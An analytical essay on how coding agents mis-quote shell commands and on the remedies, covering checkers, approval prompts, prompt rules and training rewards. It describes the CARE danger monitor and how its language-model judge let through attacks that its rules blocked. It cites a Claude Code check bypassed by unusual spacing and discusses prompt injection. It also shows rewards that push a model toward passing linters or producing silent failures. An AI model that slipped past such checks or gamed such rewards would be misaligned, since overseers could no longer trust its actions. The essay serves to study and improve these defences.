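ShellCheck's warnings would be less useful in ordinary work, where most commands are fine. Suppose 25 of every 1,000 commands would break. At the rates in QuoteBench, ShellCheck would flag about nine of those 25 and about 111 of the 975 good commands. If an agent stopped at each warning, more than nine in ten of its stops would be for good commands.

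This test put ShellCheck at a disadvantage because the tool checked the model's replies without the wrapper that caused the problem, and each reply was correct by itself. ShellCheck does have a specific warning about variables that expand on the local machine, which applies when the model writes the `ssh` part of the command.

The commit message shows a different limit, which is that ShellCheck treats the backticks as an intentional command substitution. It does warn about them in `` git commit -m "Fix `date` handling" ``, but only because they are an old notation, and it recommends `$( )` instead. An agent that followed this advice literally would write `git commit -m "Fix $(date) handling"`, and Git would still record the date.

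Checking the exit code afterward is no substitute. In QuoteBench's comparison of plain replies and tool calls, between 23.4% and 47.0% of failed commands returned zero. These were only about 1% of all commands, but a harness that retries only after a nonzero exit code would miss them.

### CARE and the limits of danger checks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a more ambitious checker, which decides whether an agent's shell command is too dangerous to run. It works in three stages:

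1. It simplifies the command without running it. For example, it removes wrappers such as `bash -c` and decodes text that someone has disguised.
2. It scores four things from 0 to 1: the kind of action, the sensitivity of the paths involved, the match with known attack patterns, and suspicious structure. The total is 0.3 × action + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure.
3. It allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. In between, it blocks the command if some of the evidence is strong enough, and otherwise asks a language model.

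In one example, a command sets up a script to run whenever the shell exits, which attackers do to keep access to a machine. The action scores 0.60 and everything else scores zero, so the total is 0.18. The language model then classifies the command as dangerous, and CARE blocks it.

The researchers compared CARE with other methods on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands:

| Method | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked |
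|---|---|---|
| A short list of forbidden patterns | 17.3% | 0% |
| A language model that judges every command | 67.3% | 11.3% |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety classifier | 82.3% | 45.9% |
| CARE without the language model | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% |

These are good results, but dangerous commands are much rarer in practice than in this test. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 100 out of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop about 76 of them, miss 24 and block about 90 safe commands, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes.

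The rate of false alarms also depends heavily on the commands. On three other test sets, CARE blocked 8% to 13% of the safe commands, though some of these contained risky-looking elements on purpose. On a set of ordinary shell tasks, it blocked one of 300 commands.

For mode errors, CARE's greater limitation is that it receives the command and some information about the file system, but not the user's request, the conversation or the model's reasoning. It would have a fair chance of stopping an agent that had read a friendly tilde as the home directory, because deleting a home directory is dangerous whatever the user asked for. It would probably allow `rm -rf .cache_temp*` in a project folder, because that looks like routine cleaning, and nothing about a commit message that runs `date` would justify blocking it. CARE checks whether a command is dangerous, and most of the mode errors that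 users report are not.

Adding a language model doesn't always make such a checker safer. The researchers ran 600 attack commands, written by a Qwen model, in a sandbox. With no protection, 74.8% succeeded, compared with 37.3% under CARE's fixed rules alone. With CARE's language model turned on, 52.5% succeeded, because it approved some commands that the rules had blocked. The researchers think this may be because the same Qwen model both wrote the attacks and judged them. If an agent's own model checks its commands for mode errors, it may likewise repeat its misreading of a symbol.

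A checker for mode errors would need a separate statement of the intended text to compare with what the program would receive. For a commit message, this check is unnecessary, because once the agent has put the message in its own field, the harness can pass it straight to Git without using Bash. The comparison would be more useful for complicated commands that developers can't easily replace with a tool.

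### Confirmation, previews and undo

Many harnesses ask the user to approve a command before it runs. This leaves the user to catch the model's quoting errors, which means noticing that backticks inside double quotes will run a program. Programmers are used to seeing backticks around names, so a command like the one with `date` looks right at a glance. If the harness displayed the command as markdown, the backticks would turn into formatting and disappear.

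A preview of the result, such as "Git will record: Fix Sat Dec 5 10:14:02 UTC 2026 handling", would be easier to judge because it requires no knowledge of Bash. However, the previews programs offer often show something else. For example, Git's `--dry-run` option lists the files a commit would include, but not the message.

Previewing a shell command can also be dangerous. People often put `echo` in front of the command so that Bash prints it instead of running it. This works for wildcards, because `echo rm -rf .cache_temp*` lists the files that `rm` would delete. But Bash runs command substitutions before `echo`, so if the text contained a command in backticks that deletes files, the preview would delete them. A safe preview therefore needs either a parser that doesn't execute anything, like the one in CARE, or a disposable copy of the environment. The Windows field study used a program that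 reports the arguments it receives. Such a program would make a good final step for a preview, as long as the substitutions also ran in the disposable copy.

Undo comes closest to Norman's advice to make systems insensitive to error. An agent can easily correct a commit message with `git commit --amend` if nobody has shared the commit yet. Deleted files are harder to recover, and a comment posted on GitHub may reach people by email within seconds. Some harnesses save a copy of the files before the agent changes them, but these copies can miss the changes that matter most. When Anthropic introduced checkpoints in Claude Code in September 2025, users could reverse changes made with its editing tools, but not changes made by Bash commands.

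Undo could not recover the lost manuscript in Norman's report because the slip that deleted the text also used up the undo. An agent that notices a problem and tries two or three repairs could lose work the same way if the harness keeps only one earlier version.

### Fixes that cause new problems

Remedies can introduce new errors. People who used the held pedal sometimes pressed or released it a fraction of a second too early or too late. This happened 18 times among the 15 participants in the second experiment. People using the pedal still made fewer errors overall, but this kind of error can't occur with a keyboard.

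Heredocs have a side effect on approval prompts. A user can often tell a harness to stop asking about a certain kind of command, such as anything that begins with `git commit`. But agents often write a heredoc commit like this:

```
git commit -m "$(cat <<'EOF'
Fix `date` handling
EOF
)"
```

The heredoc keeps the shell from executing the text in backticks, but it sits inside a command substitution, which could run any command. A cautious harness can't approve the line based only on how it begins, so it may prompt the user at every commit. Approving that exact command for future use doesn't help, because the next commit message will be different.

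Relaxing the check also has risks. Liu and colleagues cite CVE-2025-66032, a Claude Code vulnerability in which unusual spacing and abbreviated options could get a command past the check for read-only commands. But if the prompts come too often, users may start approving them without reading, or turn them off. Using `git commit -F -` with a quoted marker avoids the command substitution, and using a message file reduces the command to one short line that can stay the same every time.

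On Windows, whether a commit message file works depends on how the agent creates it. In Windows PowerShell 5.1, redirecting text to a file with `>` saves it as UTF-16, which puts a zero byte next to each ordinary English letter. Git does not accept zero bytes in a commit message, so the commit fails. If the agent explicitly asks for UTF-8, this version of PowerShell adds an invisible marker at the start of the file, and Git records it as part of the title. Newer versions save plain UTF-8 by default. In either version, the agent can avoid the problem by creating the file with an editing tool that writes plain UTF-8 without going through the shell.

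## Training and instruction remedies

Safe methods such as message files help only if the agent uses them. Where developers can't remove the shell, they have to train the model to choose a safe method or tell it to in the prompt. Employers have long tried both approaches on workers, with mixed results.

### What training does for people

Much of the experimental evidence on routine slips concerns the postcompletion error, in which a person achieves the main goal and forgets the last step, such as taking the original out of the photocopier. Like many mode errors, it happens to people who know the procedure, though it is not itself a mode error.

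*The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) reviews several experiments based on one computer game. To destroy an enemy ship, players had to switch on a "tracker", fire, and then switch the tracker off. They sometimes forgot the last step. In 2006, Byrne and Davis compared praise, reports of poor performance, retraining and practice alone as remedies. Errors fell in every group over the sessions, but no remedy worked better than practice alone. The error disappeared when they changed the procedure so that players switched the tracker off before the end of the task.

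Chung and Byrne used the same game in 2008 to test reminders. A moving cue that appeared just before the forgotten step eliminated the error, while a static one that appeared earlier had no reliable effect.

Practice may help less with errors that are closer to mode errors. In a 1992 experiment by Lee, people traded shares using several windows, and sometimes looked something up in one window and then kept typing there by mistake. *Post-completion errors in problem solving* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2005) reports that practice did not change how often these errors occurred. Norman's theory suggests that practice could make capture errors worse by strengthening the habit that takes over, but Lee's results don't show that.

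The 2005 paper also shows that people can know a rule and still fail to follow it. Students solved river-crossing puzzles in their heads, some of which required sending the boat back at the end. On a checklist for the practice puzzle, all 36 students recognised this step as part of the solution, and 33 rated it very important. They still forgot the equivalent step on 44 of 96 later occasions. Menus that listed the boat among the things to move reduced the error rate from 59% to 32%, so a static cue can sometimes help. When the three puzzles were analysed separately, however, the difference was significant in only one.

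Training helps more with mistakes, where the person lacks knowledge. In error management training, learners get little guidance, work on hard tasks, and hear that errors are a useful way to learn. *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, a 2008 meta-analysis by Keith and Frese, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. All 24 compared this method with another kind of training, and 21 taught people to use software or search databases. The effect size *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

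| Studies included | Number | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 0.44 |
| Tested during training | 4 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Tested after training | 20 | 0.56 |
| Test tasks similar to the training tasks | 13 | 0.20 |
| Test tasks that needed new solutions | 11 | 0.80 |
| Software gave clear feedback | 17 | 0.56 |
| Software gave unclear feedback | 7 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Compared with step-by-step instruction | 16 | 0.58 |
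| Compared with exploration without encouragement to make errors | 13 | 0.19 |

An effect of 0.44 means the average trainee did better than about 67% of the comparison group. For tasks that needed new solutions, the figure is about 79%. The evidence that encouraging errors helps in itself is weaker, because the 0.19 in the last row is significant only on a one-sided test. The difference between clear and unclear feedback was not significant (p = 0.08), though one of the method's worst results came from database searching, where beginners can't easily tell a good search from a bad one.

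These studies measured task performance, not how often people slipped. Keith and Frese explain the benefit by saying that errors reveal gaps in a person's understanding, which is a reason to expect fewer mistakes but little reason to expect fewer slips from someone who already understands the task.

### Quoting rules in prompts

The easiest way to correct a model is to add a rule to its prompt. Unlike training, this doesn't change the model's weights, so the harness has to send the rule again in every session.

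Some of these rules are too general to help a model that can't quote correctly. For example, the Bash tool description in one open-source coding agent includes an instruction to get the quoting right but no explanation of how. The same description also includes a fixed recipe for commit messages, which is to always pass them in a heredoc. A recipe is much easier to follow because the model doesn't have to notice that a message is risky. It fails only in unusual cases, such as a message about heredocs that contains the closing marker on a line by itself.

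Other rules are simple but incomplete. In pull request 20645 for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, a reviewer objected that advice to use single quotes was insufficient. The reviewer was right, because an apostrophe in the text ends a single-quoted string. A complete rule would also have to explain how to include an apostrophe, which would make it about as hard to follow as Bash's own rules.

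Recipes can also conflict. The heredoc recipe contradicts Awesome Copilot's rule against writing files with heredocs in VS Code. Each may be right for its own harness, but a developer who copies either one to another agent could introduce the error the other was meant to prevent.

QuoteBench's advice on escaping helped some of the weaker models considerably, but helped the strongest ones little or not at all. The emoticon study's warning hardly changed the average error rate. These results are roughly what we would expect from the human experiments.

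The comparison with people is weaker for habituation. Lee's participants seemed to stop noticing static feedback as they got used to it. A model starts each session afresh, so it can't become habituated to a notice over several weeks. But in a long session, the rule may be many thousands of words away from the command it applies to. Researchers could test whether the distance matters by placing the same quoting rule at different distances from the command.

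### BashCoder-R1

Training can build the rule into the model instead. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BashCoder-R1*, trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to write more robust Bash. They did this in three stages:

1. They continued the model's pretraining on 676,524 Bash scripts, with comments removed, and 300,000 samples of other code and text.
2. They fine-tuned it on 12,334 examples, each with a task, some reasoning about what could go wrong, and a command or script. Six experienced administrators reviewed and corrected the material.
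3. They used reinforcement learning on 1,824 of the hardest examples. The model wrote eight answers to each task, software scored them, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely.

The score for each answer in the third stage was

R = 0.3 × syntax + 0.5 × robustness + 0.2 × format

Each part is either 0 or 1. An answer gets the syntax point if `bash -n` can parse it, the robustness point if ShellCheck has no complaints at all, and the format point if at least three steps of reasoning come before the code. The software never runs the command to calculate the score. (The team did run the multi-line scripts earlier, when choosing examples for the second stage.)

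The table compares the result with the standard instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model, on 773 single-line commands and 179 longer scripts.

| Test | Qwen, single-line | BashCoder-R1, single-line | Qwen, scripts | BashCoder-R1, scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses, with no ShellCheck complaints | 45.7% | 96.0% | 12.3% | 79.3% |
| Passes a functional test | 92.9% | 93.0% | 91.1% | 93.9% |

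The model became much better at satisfying ShellCheck, which was half of its reward, but it passed just one more single-line task and wrote five more scripts that worked. Results were similar when only the reinforcement learning stage was removed for comparison. Including that stage raised the number of scripts that satisfied ShellCheck from 81 to 142, and the number that worked from 162 to 168.

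Scores on the single-line tests had little room to improve further, because 54 of the tests failed for every model, apparently due to strict formatting or timing requirements. Other tests may have been too lenient. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, passed 695 functional tests although only 651 of its commands had valid syntax, so at least 44 passed despite failing the syntax check. Either the tests missed obvious failures or the software extracted the code differently for the two checks.

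ShellCheck's complaints do matter for some quoting errors. It warns about a variable without quotes, which can make a script delete the wrong files when a name contains a space. But for text that should stay literal, its advice can point the wrong way, as it did with the message about `date`. The reward would make this worse. Suppose the commit message is supposed to mention the variable `$HOME`:

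| Command | ShellCheck | Score, if the format is right | What Git records |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git commit -m "Explain why $HOME is unset"` | No complaint | 1.0 | The path of the user's home directory |
| `git commit -m 'Explain why $HOME is unset'` | Notes that `$HOME` won't expand in single quotes | 0.5 | `$HOME` |

The reward would teach the model to prefer the wrong command. ShellCheck's rules are based on the assumption that someone who writes `$HOME` wants its value, which is usually right for scripts and often wrong for prose. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis misses some problems, but their examples are race conditions and environment-specific failures.

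### Rewards that miss silent failures

Running each command during training would be an improvement, but it depends on what the reward measures. In the usual version of the reinforcement learning method that BashCoder-R1 uses, software compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight commands to record the message "Fix \`date\` handling". Five protect the backticks and three let Bash run `date`. All eight return an exit code of zero. If the reward is 1 for that code, every command gets the average reward and an advantage of zero, so training can't teach the model to prefer the correct five. If the reward is 1 only when Git records the intended message, the correct commands have an advantage of about +0.77 and the others about −1.29.

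A reward based on exit codes could also make things worse by teaching the model to replace errors the user can see with ones they probably won't notice. If the commit message is "Don't call \`date\` twice", plain single quotes cause a syntax error and earn no reward, whereas double quotes produce a commit with the wrong text and earn full reward. In QuoteBench, silent failures were a large enough share of all failures for this to matter.

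Quoting is a good place to improve rewards because, as Li and colleagues point out in QuoteBench, the parsers' rules are public and software can check the final state exactly. A program could generate many training tasks by choosing awkward text at random, asking the model to write it somewhere, and comparing the result with the original byte by byte. QuoteBench's own tasks should stay out of the training set if they will be used as a test later.

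Error management training also carries over best here. Sampling eight answers and learning from the bad ones is a kind of deliberate practice with errors, and it works only if the feedback shows which ones were bad. A developer has an advantage over someone who trains people, because a person learning a word processor sees only what the screen shows, while a developer can base the model's reward on anything a program can measure, including an invisible marker at the start of a file.

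### Separating instructions from data

Developers also train models to distinguish instructions from data, mainly to prevent prompt injection, where a web page or file contains orders intended for the agent. They commonly plant such orders in documents and train the model to carry out the user's request without obeying them.

This problem resembles mode confusion, but it concerns how the model treats text it reads. In the most serious quoting failure users have reported, an agent repeated a stranger's comment inside double quotes, and the shell ran a command contained in the comment. The model may have treated the comment purely as data, but Bash ran the command anyway, so better separation of instructions and data inside the model would not have helped.

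It wouldn't obviously help with emoticons either. When a user ends a request with a friendly tilde, the tilde and the instruction come from the same person in the same message, and the model has to work out that the tilde is decoration.

The training might reduce a different error, in which models copy the marks around text as if they were part of the text. Models did this with the angle brackets in QuoteBench's pilot of structured operations and the code fence in dotCMS's prompt. Running the same quoting tasks on a model before and after such training would test this directly.

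### Moving to another harness

Even training with a perfect reward could cause errors later. If a model were always trained with an extra shell that removes one backslash, it would learn to add one. In a harness without the extra shell, the added backslashes would remain in files.

Some evidence suggests that models become specialised to the harness they trained with. *DCAS* (2026) compares coding models in several harnesses, which it calls scaffolds. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt varied less between harnesses for every base model than for any fine-tuned one, which suggests that training created the differences. But a base model that solves very few tasks in any harness will necessarily score similarly in all of them, which could also explain the result. The harnesses also differed in several ways at once, including their tool-call formats, parsers and handling of long conversations.

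*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested two models fine-tuned for SWE-agent on writing a missing method in Django, a web framework. The smaller model scored 24.51 in the SWE-agent harness with a limit of ten steps, but only 5.85 without the harness. The larger model scored 39.62 with the harness and 66.57 without it. Before fine-tuning, the models also did better without the harness, so the small fine-tuned model is the exception. It may have become dependent on SWE-agent's conventions. The larger model's lower score in the harness seems to be mostly due to the step limit, because it scored 63.51 when the limit was raised to 75.

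Models also learn the form of their actions from their training examples. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) removed the file-editing actions from examples meant mainly to teach a model to find functions in a codebase. A model trained on the altered examples fixed far fewer bugs on a test set of 50 fairly easy problems. Evidently, the model needed to practice using the edit command as well as finding the right place in the code.

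But *DCAS* also reports that training on examples that included planning, all collected in one harness, improved performance in harnesses the model had never encountered. Plans may transfer well because they don't depend much on the tool's syntax. If so, quoting habits should transfer badly.

None of these experiments counted quoting errors. To count them, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with direct execution and the other with an extra shell, and then test both copies in both settings with an accurate description of the execution path. If the second copy kept adding backslashes when told that its command would run directly, training would have caused a capture error. Mixing both settings in training, with accurate descriptions, might prevent this error by teaching the model to use the description. If the descriptions were inaccurate, the model would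 learn to ignore them.

### Where the lesson is stored

A developer can correct every copy of a model by changing its weights once, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots one at a time, and they forget some of it. This makes it worthwhile to train models against errors that are too rare to justify a course for people. A bad reward is also more harmful because it affects every copy. A model that learned to prefer double quotes for the wrong reason would use them for all its users, while the same habit in a trainee would affect only that person's work.

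Retraining is also a more promising remedy for models than it was for Byrne and Davis's players, because it changes the model's weights. The retrained players still had to remember the last step under pressure, and their trainers couldn't adjust the habit directly. Reinforcement learning can make the wrong character less likely in the contexts where the model tends to write it. The BashCoder-R1 results don't show whether this eliminates slips or only makes them rarer, because the reward measured something else.

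Error management training assumes that learners retain what they learn from errors. A deployed model can detect that Git recorded a date, correct the commit and quote the next message properly, but the next session starts without that lesson unless someone saves it. Even within a session, the record of earlier errors can do harm, as it did in the experiment where models added up numbers from a dictionary.

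Developers can save such lessons outside the weights. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) describes a method that turns records of past work into packs of written skills, and tests whether a pack made for one harness helps in another. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a pack from a harness called Pi raised the share of bugs fixed in a second harness, CC, from 76.1% to 79.2%. A pack from CC raised Pi's score from 73.5% to 80.4%, compared with 75.4% for Pi's own pack. Across four tests, packs moved between harnesses raised scores by 3.1 to 7.3 points.

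Developers can also put lessons into the harness. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), an automatic process improved a harness's tools, memory and middleware while the harness was running OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers then used the finished harness, unchanged, with three other models and two other reasoning settings. All five scores rose, by between 2.3 and 10.1 points, though the smallest gain amounts to only two of the 89 tasks. A developer who replaces the model can keep the lessons in the harness but loses those trained into the old model's weights.

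Both results are for coding tasks in general. The overall score could rise even if a few lessons cause errors in the new setting.
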